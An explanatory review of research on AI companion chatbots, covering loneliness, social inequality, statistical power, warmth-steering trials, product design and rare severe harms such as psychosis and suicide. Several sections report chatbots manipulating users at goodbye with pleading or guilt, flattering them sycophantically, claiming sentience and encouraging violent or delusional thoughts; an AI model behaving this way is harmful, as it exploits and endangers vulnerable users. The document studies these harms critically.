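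*Self-Expansion Through AI*, a November 2026 study by Ali Sahandi and Jaime Banks, uses latent profile analysis to group people with similar combinations of survey answers, rather than sorting them by a single motive. The researchers reanalysed data from 467 adults in the US and UK who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. The answers covered practical motives, how enriching the exchanges felt, how connected people felt to the AI, whether they thought it could feel, and how far it had become part of their sense of self.

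Users fell into five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Practical and social motives rose together, so people who valued the AI's usefulness also tended to value its company. Some people had deep bonds with the AI without attributing a mind to it, so seeing a chatbot as humanlike can't be the only way people come to be affected by it.

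People in the more intimate profiles felt much more cared for and connected, but the profiles differed only weakly in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI meets immediate needs without resolving a wider lack of human connection. However, the profiles were based partly on how close people felt to the AI, so a strong link with feeling connected is unsurprising. The survey can't show whether an intimate bond changed anyone's loneliness.

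Their review of earlier work includes a study that sorted companion chatbot users into seven groups, including "Fulfilled Dependent", "Lonely Moderate" and "Well-Adjusted Moderate". If those groups are real, people with similar levels of use can have very different lives, and people can depend on a chatbot without being unhappy.

### The argument that companions deepen inequality

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, combine the ideas about isolation into a broader argument in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper as a framework built on existing evidence, not a new trial.

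The argument is that people with strong family ties and friendships tend to use AI companions as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation. Lonely people, and people with little access to mental health care, are more likely to use them as a substitute. Over time, this second group may get less practice with other people and lose social skills, which the Singapore researchers call social deskilling. Companions would then benefit people who already have support, while isolated people would fall further behind.

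The researchers also borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. They consider regulation the most pressing gap because many countries treat companions as ordinary consumer apps. They recommend age-appropriate design, limits on manipulative features, mandatory procedures for users in crisis, and support for human connection. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) makes a related argument about commercial incentives, that some companions are designed to deepen users' dependence at the expense of their well-being.

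Research on early internet use offers a precedent. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues found small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. SmarterArticles reports that the harm had largely disappeared when they returned to the same households. In a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" model, and the Singapore researchers use the same phrase.

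Kraut also co-authored the Character.AI survey, which tested much the same pattern for companion chatbots. The survey supports the first step of the inequality argument, because people with fewer close ties were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. It doesn't confirm that such use is worse for them than for people with more close ties, because the interaction with network size could have been in either direction.

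Companions could also widen inequality if they harmed everyone equally but isolated people used them more. The survey's figures suggest that this effect would be tiny. Suppose companionship use really lowers well-being by 0.22 points, and 15% of people with small networks use chatbots this way compared with 9% of those with large ones:

added inequality = (0.15 − 0.09) × 0.22 = 0.013 points

The gap in well-being between the same two groups is about 0.98 points. All of these people already used Character.AI, so the difference in uptake across the whole population could be much larger. Still, a serious increase in inequality would probably require either a much larger difference in uptake or much greater harm to isolated users, and no study has established harm that large. Most trials also last only a few weeks, which is too short for a loss of social skills to appear.

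### Why moderator findings often fail to repeat

A moderator finding is much harder to establish than an average effect, because it compares two effects, each of which is uncertain. Suppose a trial randomly assigns half of its N participants to a chatbot and half to a comparison group. Half of each group are isolated. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of each estimate (its standard error squared) is:

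- overall effect: 1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2) = 4/N
- effect among isolated people only: 1/(N/4) + 1/(N/4) = 8/N
- difference between the effects on isolated and other people: 8/N + 8/N = 16/N

The standard error is therefore 2/√N for the overall effect and 4/√N for the difference. Because the standard error for the difference is twice as large, detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many, because the standard error must be halved again.

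For example, assume that a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.25 standard deviations in isolated people and 0.15 in others. The overall effect is 0.20 and the difference is 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, its true size must be about 2.8 standard errors:

- overall effect: N = 4 × 2.8² / 0.20² = 784
- difference: N = 16 × 2.8² / 0.10² = 12,544

If only 12% of participants were isolated, the trial would need about 30,000 people. Unless it used starting scores to improve precision, even the French trial, with 12,365 people, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more between two equal halves of its sample.

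A trial with 784 people would have about an 11% chance of detecting the 0.10 difference. If it did, it would overestimate the difference, because an estimate would have to reach 0.28 to be statistically significant. A second team that planned its trial around 0.28 would recruit too few people and probably find no significant difference, so the two trials could disagree even if both teams had done honest work.

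Testing many moderators makes false findings more likely. If a chatbot has the same effect on everyone, a study that tests ten unrelated moderators at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. The Character.AI survey tested eight interactions of companionship use with intensity, disclosure or network size. Two were significant, and only the one for disclosure would survive a standard correction for eight tests.

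In the abstract of an early version of that study, Zhang, Zhao and Hancock wrote that companionship use was linked to lower well-being particularly among people who "lack strong human social support". The final version found no evidence that the link was stronger in this group.

The same risk appears in Guingrich and Graziano's study, which tested 29 possible predictors of how humanlike 78 Replika users considered chatbots. One method kept 20 predictors, including mental health vulnerability, and explained 75% of the variation. A more cautious method, designed to find patterns that would hold in new data, kept six and explained 35%. The six included wanting company but not mental health vulnerability.

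Measuring improvement in points rather than percentages can also create a moderator. If a chatbot cuts everyone's loneliness by 10%, someone who starts at 60 points improves by 6 and someone who starts at 30 improves by 3. The lonelier person gains twice as much in points but the same in percentage terms.

However, the strongest versions of the two hypotheses are easier to test. If half the people in a trial were isolated, and a chatbot lowered their loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations but raised everyone else's by 0.2, the average effect would be zero, but the effects on the two groups would differ by 0.4 standard deviations. A trial with 784 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

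Cathy Mengying Fang told AI Frontiers that a follow-up to the MIT trial could select people who were already severely lonely. With a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, the trial could show whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. To show whether they respond differently from other people, the researchers would also have to recruit people who aren't lonely and, before seeing the data, name the difference between the two groups' responses as their main test.

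## How the design of the product changes the result

Even a trial limited to severely lonely people could produce different results for Replika, ChatGPT and a therapy chatbot. Products labeled "AI companions" also differ in ways that could change a study's results.

| Feature | How products differ | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Therabot delivers therapy, while Replika offers company | Whether symptoms or loneliness improve |
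| Warmth | Some chatbots claim feelings of their own, and others stay formal | Comfort and attachment |
| Memory | Some chatbots recall earlier conversations, and others start afresh | Whether people feel known |
| Limits on use | Researchers often set sessions of 10 or 15 minutes, while commercial apps are available at any hour | Dose |
| Crisis handling | Staff read Therabot's messages during its trial, and models differ in how well they spot a crisis | Rare severe harms |
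| Business model | Some apps show advertisements, and many sell subscriptions or extras | Whether the company profits from longer conversations |

Companion apps typically make money from engagement, as De Freitas notes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites XiaoIce as a companion that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. It hypothesises that such incentives lead to harmful designs, but leaves this for others to test.

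### Comparing products also compares their users

In one set of surveys that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Replika's design may create closeness, but people who want a close bond with a chatbot may also be more likely to choose Replika.

Two products can appear to have different effects when neither has any, because different people choose them. Suppose lonely people score 3 on a loneliness scale and other people score 2, whichever chatbot they use. If 70% of Replika users and 30% of ChatGPT users are lonely, a survey would show averages of 2.7 for Replika users and 2.3 for ChatGPT users. That 0.4-point gap would come entirely from who chose each chatbot.

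A company can also change its product and its users at the same time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports that Character.AI banned under-18s in October 2025. If users surveyed after the ban were happier than those surveyed before it, the cause might be a better product or the loss of teenage users.

Randomly assigning people to products removes this problem, as in the trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT. But two finished products differ in so many ways that such a trial can't show which feature mattered. Researchers can find out by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same, as Fang and colleagues did with voice and text.

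### Turning up the warmth of one chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the strength of a chatbot's relationship-seeking, or behaviour that invites a personal bond. This includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The "dose" in the title is the strength of this behaviour, not the amount of use.

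They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one of the middle layers:

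new activations = original activations + strength × steering vector

Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes formal, distant replies more likely. The researchers could adjust the strength of this effect, and in the trials they set it to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The researchers steered the model rather than telling it to be warm or formal, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

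However, the steering vector changed both the model's warmth and how readily it told users what they wanted to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Some of the effects of relationship-seeking may therefore come from agreement and flattery. Differences in general ability are a less likely explanation, because the model's scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little within the trials' range.

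### Four weeks with warmer and colder versions

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, and AISI reported on the same people's use of AI for emotional support. They talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each person's chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether the topics were emotional or political. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

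The table compares people in the main trial who had one of the two relationship-seeking versions with those who had one of the two relationship-avoiding versions. Points are out of 100, and SD means standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
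| Separation distress | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) | 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness and social connection) | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10), not significant |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were highest at a warmth strength of 0.5 and lower at 1. Two sound studies could therefore disagree if one compared an unmodified chatbot with a moderately warm one and found that warmth appeals to people, while the other compared moderate with extreme warmth and found that it puts them off. The researchers tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

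Many commercial models may be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models to the same 100 prompts. The median model released in 2025 was rated about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a strength of 0.28.

The appeal of warmth also shrank over time. People rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal, relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, a 62% reduction. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people got bored with them, and ratings of the formal versions rose by 0.19 as people got used to them, so each change explains about half of the reduction. Companies that train chatbots on ratings of single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much people value warmth in the long run.

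The study measured separation distress with a single question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations had finished. Distress rose over the month with every version, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The 6-point difference in the table is the effect of warmth averaged over the four weeks.

The result for emotional health is precise enough that warmth is unlikely to have helped or harmed by more than 0.05 standard deviations. But everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either version was better than no chatbot, and it doesn't contradict the rise in loneliness in the French trial.

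Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health either, although people clearly noticed it. A lack of memory is therefore less likely to explain why the chatbot in the Canadian trial did worse than a fellow student.

After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether this meant harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people from the single-session trial. The emotional group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the political group was better off, which suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

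This last comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials. Both trials drew on the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for a single session. The same caution applies to the finding that people were more likely to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month than after one session.

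Relationship-seeking raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in the four-week trial but had no detectable effect in the single-session trial. People in the four-week trial answered at their last session, while people in the single-session trial answered a month after their only conversation. The results may differ because of the number of conversations, the time since the last one, or both.

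### One extra person in 23

Averages could hide a group of people who were becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues estimated how each person's separation distress and liking for the chatbot changed over the month.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% (the "dependency" pattern) | 18.1% |

The idea that people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less comes from addiction research. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones, by about one extra person for every 23 users. The published odds ratio implies an increase from roughly 21% of people to 25%. The estimate was one extra person in 11 when relationship-seeking versions with emotional topics were compared with relationship-avoiding versions with political topics.

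The figure of one in 23 is uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to get a significant result. With about 800 people in each group, a conventional 95% confidence interval would range from almost no extra people to about one in 12. The statistical evidence for the combined comparison is stronger (p = 0.002).

The pattern isn't a diagnosis, because the main classification used only the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 points out of 100 while their liking fell by one point would count. A clinician would want to know whether the person had lost control of their use, kept going despite harm, or neglected work and relationships. The trial set how often people chatted, so it couldn't show whether they struggled to stop. Some participants may also have been sad to lose a paid daily routine, which could inflate the overall 23% but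 doesn't easily explain a difference between randomly assigned groups.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Besides a generally warm style, some products use specific tactics to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to a farewell was manipulative.

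| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

Five of the six apps used such tactics, in 37.4% of replies on average. That average excludes Flourish, a wellness app that De Freitas advises and holds shares in. Including Flourish would lower the figure to 31%.

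The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" after only four exchanges without meaning to manipulate anyone. But even if we don't count replies that used only this tactic as manipulative, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still were. In some, the companion pleaded that it needed the user or pretended to hold them back by the arm.

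The apps differ so much that we learn little about a product from the label "AI companion." Designs can also vary within one app. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a person who always talks to one character could see far more or far less manipulation than the average.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 people to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and randomly assigned the companion's reply. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective alternative was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to push back in anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment explained the extra time.

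The abstract describes this as an increase in engagement of "up to 14×". The ratio is so large because people hardly wrote anything after a neutral goodbye, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half. Many conversations also end without a goodbye. In the three sets of chat records the researchers examined, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained one. If 20% of conversations include a goodbye, 37% of goodbyes trigger a tactic, and each tactic is as effective as the best one, the average effect is:

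0.20 × 0.37 × 82 seconds = 6 seconds per conversation

That is too little to explain why some people become heavy users. But goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the most engaged users would encounter these tactics more often. The experiment didn't measure loneliness or dependence, and nobody has tested what happens when a companion pleads with the same person every night for months.

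Market pressure may not remove the most effective tactic, which is to hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say. In another experiment, this hint put people off no more than a neutral goodbye did, whereas a needy or coercive farewell made them much more inclined to stop using the app. US lawmakers have mostly concentrated on disclosure. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most state bills on chatbot safety require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, which users generally know already.

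### When the product changes after the study

A study can also describe a product that no longer exists. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back after paying users complained. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and acknowledged that some users had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI also removed newer models quickly, including GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

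Many users said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by sending identical messages from 14 emotional scenarios to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

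Empathy scores barely differed, but the newer models were better at spotting a crisis and more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In a scenario about a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for recognising the crisis early on, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

The users may still have been right. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room to detect a difference, and the test used GPT-5-mini, not the larger GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o as the default. The researchers' company also built the scoring system. Users may have been reacting to something an empathy score doesn't measure. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognised distress but then moved on to solving the problem more often than GPT-4.1 did, even when users had made clear they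 didn't want advice.

Such a change could affect loneliness if people feel less heard when they get a list of suggestions. This is a guess, because neither study measured how users felt afterwards. Two trials of "ChatGPT" a year apart test different products, and a survey that follows people for a year may span several versions. The group of people using each version also changes over time. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, so a survey of them would have described an unusually loyal group.

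Researchers who want others to be able to interpret their results should therefore record:

- the exact model and the dates when people used it
- any instructions they gave the chatbot
- whether it remembered earlier conversations
- the tone settings, since ChatGPT users can now adjust its warmth and enthusiasm
- any time limits, notifications, advertisements or paid features
- how it responded to mentions of suicide or self-harm
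- any updates during the study

Kirk and colleagues named the model they used, Llama-3.1-70B, and published their prompts. They ran their studies between 4 April and 25 June 2025. Because anyone can download the model, another team could test the same one years later.

That is harder with a commercial app, since the company may change it without notice and keep its instructions secret. Researchers could instead send the app a fixed set of messages at the start and end of a study and save the replies. If the tone of the replies changed, the researchers would know that the product had changed during the study. If several teams sent the same messages, they could also compare how relationship-seeking their chatbots had been, even after the companies had withdrawn those chatbots.

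## Average effects and rare severe harms

Even a trial of a chatbot that never changes can miss a serious harm if few people suffer it. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 1 point, on the scale from 20 to 80, for 999 people in every 1,000. The remaining person has a psychotic episode, meaning that they lose touch with reality, and becomes 40 points lonelier:

average effect = 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × 40 = −0.96

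Without that person the average would be −1, so the harm barely shows in the average. If they are in hospital and miss the final survey, it doesn't show at all. A trial's finding of a small average benefit and a doctor's report of a severe harm could both be correct for this chatbot.

### What a trial with no cases can rule out

Researchers can count severe events separately, but most chatbot trials are too small for the count to be reassuring. Suppose that none of the 981 people who completed the MIT trial had a psychotic episode. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^981. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

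(1 − p)^981 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 981 = 0.3%

This shortcut, 3 divided by the number of people, is called the rule of three. The trial would therefore be consistent with an episode in about one of every 330 people. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a trial of this size would still have a 37% chance of seeing no cases. The trial could also have missed cases among the 1,558 people who enrolled but did not finish, because someone in crisis may be especially likely to leave.

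Some people have psychotic episodes or attempt suicide without ever using a chatbot, so researchers also need a comparison group. Suppose a chatbot doubles the rate of an event from 0.1% to 0.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need:

n = 2.8² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 people

Even the French trial, with 12,365 people, would have only about a 30% chance of detecting such a rare harm if it had two equal groups. More common problems, such as the "dependency" pattern that Kirk and colleagues estimated to affect one extra person in 23, are easier to find.

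A 0.1% rate of severe harm can still affect many people. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. If ChatGPT severely harmed an extra 0.1% of them, that would be 800,000 people, and at the 0.3% upper bound it would be 2.4 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because nobody has measured the extra rate. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, treats harms such as dependence as documented in some groups but not yet measured across whole populations.

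### Users in crisis are not all users harmed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. The table below lists these shares, and its last column applies them to 800 million users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
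| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The weekly figures don't give a yearly rate either. If the same people showed suicidal intent every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if different people did each week, it could approach 8%.

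Detecting rare events also produces many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off those estimates might be. A detector could also miss people who hide their distress.

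Even a perfect detector wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines harm as being worse off than the user would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Someone who was already suicidal before opening ChatGPT counts towards OpenAI's 0.15% whether the conversation helped, hurt or made no difference.

The same problem applies to deaths. Suppose that without chatbots, 10 in every 100,000 people would die by suicide each year, which is roughly the worldwide rate. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 800 more deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent 800. In both cases, tens of thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, and some would have discussed suicide with it.

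Surveys of users can measure exposure to bad advice more directly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is far from rare, but the figure depends on what the adolescents counted as encouragement, and it doesn't show how many harmed themselves as a result.

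### Case reports, health records and lawsuits

Doctors' case reports describe individual harms in detail but can't show how common they are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time someone used a chatbot. Such cases often have other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on his manic episode, so the chatbot may have worsened it without starting it.

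*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

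These logs are strong evidence of how badly chatbots can respond. But the researchers kept only logs that showed delusions, so we can't use the study to estimate how common such cases are. The study also has no logs from similar people who stayed well. Chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with them, in which case sycophancy alone could not explain who became deluded.

Health records come closer to giving a rate of harm because researchers know how many patients' records they searched. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes were consistent with harm from chatbot use, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as for company or talk therapy.

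Clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so these numbers depend on whether the subject happened to come up. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, says enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That warning can be sensible without proof that chatbots cause harm, since a patient with schizophrenia may lose little by being careful.

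Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new symptoms in 3 previously healthy patients.

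Bergson and colleagues measured something different from OpenAI, although they write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. Their figure is the share of patients whose clinicians recorded such a case over more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause.

The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known to be sycophantic, in May 2024. However, that period covers nearly 60% of the time they studied, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout, so cases would probably have risen even if GPT-4o were no more dangerous than earlier models. As the researchers say, their study can't establish cause.

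Court cases can reveal evidence that researchers rarely see, such as complete chat logs and internal company documents. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his 15-year-old son expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has argued in the litigation that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

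A complaint gives one side's account, and the number of lawsuits depends on who finds a lawyer as well as on who is harmed. The lawsuits are also not all independent evidence. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, because the states had coordinated and used the same lawyers.

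### Can Replika prevent suicide?

The best-known evidence that an AI companion saves lives also consists of individual reports. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty, or 3%, wrote unprompted that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said it had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

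Those students may well be right, but the survey had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without Replika. Many people who consider suicide never attempt it, and some of the 30 might have turned to a friend. When the researchers collected their data in late 2021, Replika also referred people who mentioned suicide to crisis hotlines, so a student could have credited Replika with help that came partly from a hotline.

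The students were also describing past crises from memory, and people who are fond of Replika may give it too much credit. But the 3% figure could also be too low, because other students may have had similar experiences without mentioning them. The outcome is unclear because Maples and colleagues describe it in the abstract as halting suicidal thoughts and in the results as preventing an attempt, which is a much stronger claim.

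A bigger problem is that someone who felt worse after a week with Replika and deleted it would not have qualified for the survey, and someone who died could not have answered it. The survey could have produced the same 3% even if Replika had caused more deaths than it prevented.

The figure is also weak evidence about Replika users in general, because the respondents were all students and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. The survey doesn't justify multiplying 3% by the almost 25 million users that Maples and colleagues give for Replika to estimate 750,000 prevented attempts. De Freitas cites the result as 3% of "Replika users", without mentioning that the respondents were students or that there was no control group.

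Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critique in the same journal in November 2025. According to SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a University of Vermont news item, they objected that Maples and colleagues had left out how Replika was marketed and used. Maples and colleagues replied that marketing, particularly after they had collected their data, couldn't show who used Replika in 2021, and that half of their sample were men and 37% women.

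The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a polemical blog post by one of the critics, argues that many people came to Replika for romance or sex, and that readers needed to know this to interpret the results. This is a fair point about whom the survey represents, but it doesn't settle whether Replika helped the 30 students.

The post's objection to causal claims matters more. It quotes Maples telling an interviewer that the work "actually has proven" that AI companions can halt suicidal thoughts. A survey like this can't prove that, and the paper itself warns that selection bias makes further study necessary before drawing conclusions about effectiveness.

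### The people trials leave out

Researchers who test mental health treatments often exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic, in order to protect them. This can remove most of the severe harm from a trial. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are at high risk, and that the chatbot causes a severe episode in 5% of them but only 0.01% of everyone else:

rate among all users = 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.06%

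A trial without the high-risk group would find a rate of about 0.01%, when the true rate is 0.06%. Recruiting more low-risk people would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate. The example is invented, but the Vanderbilt cases suggest the concern is realistic, since 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before.

Excluding these people can also hide benefits. If Replika does prevent suicides, a trial that turned away everyone with suicidal thoughts would be unlikely to show it.

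Close supervision also makes a trial safer than ordinary use. Therabot, for example, might have been less safe without the staff who monitored its messages. Researchers could use similar supervision to include more high-risk people, as long as they didn't present the results as evidence about an unsupervised app.

### Methods that suit rare harms

Adverse-event reporting lets doctors, patients and families report suspected harms to a central body, as they do for medicines. Such a system could reveal a new kind of harm, or a sudden increase in harms after a model update. According to an October 2025 article in Psychiatric Times, there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Østergaard has called for clinicians to publish case reports with patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

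Reports alone can't give a rate, because many cases go unreported and publicity can prompt more people to come forward. Summaries can also distort them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the Danish study and classifies chatbot use as having "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides. The Danish researchers had written that their findings were not evidence of a causal effect.

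A case-control study starts with people who have already had the rare event and compares their past chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. Here is an invented example with 170 people in each group:

| | Had a first psychotic episode | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots heavily beforehand | 57 | 34 |
| Did not | 113 | 136 |

odds ratio = (57 × 136) / (34 × 113) = 2.0

For a rare event, an odds ratio of 2 means that heavy users had about twice the risk. With 340 people, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, while a trial would need 47,000 people in the earlier example.

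The drawback is that nobody assigned the heavy use at random. Early psychosis can keep people up all night talking to a chatbot before they are diagnosed, which would make the chatbot look like the cause. Families searching for an explanation may also remember chatbot use that other families forget. Dated chat logs would help with both problems, since researchers could count only recorded use from before the first symptoms.

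With users' consent, researchers could also link chatbot accounts to health records and check whether a person was more likely to be admitted to hospital after their use increased than during periods of lighter use. As in the study of Replika users on Reddit, this comparison would remove the effect of stable differences between people, but not the effect of events such as a breakup. Researchers would also need cooperation from the companies, which control the usage data.

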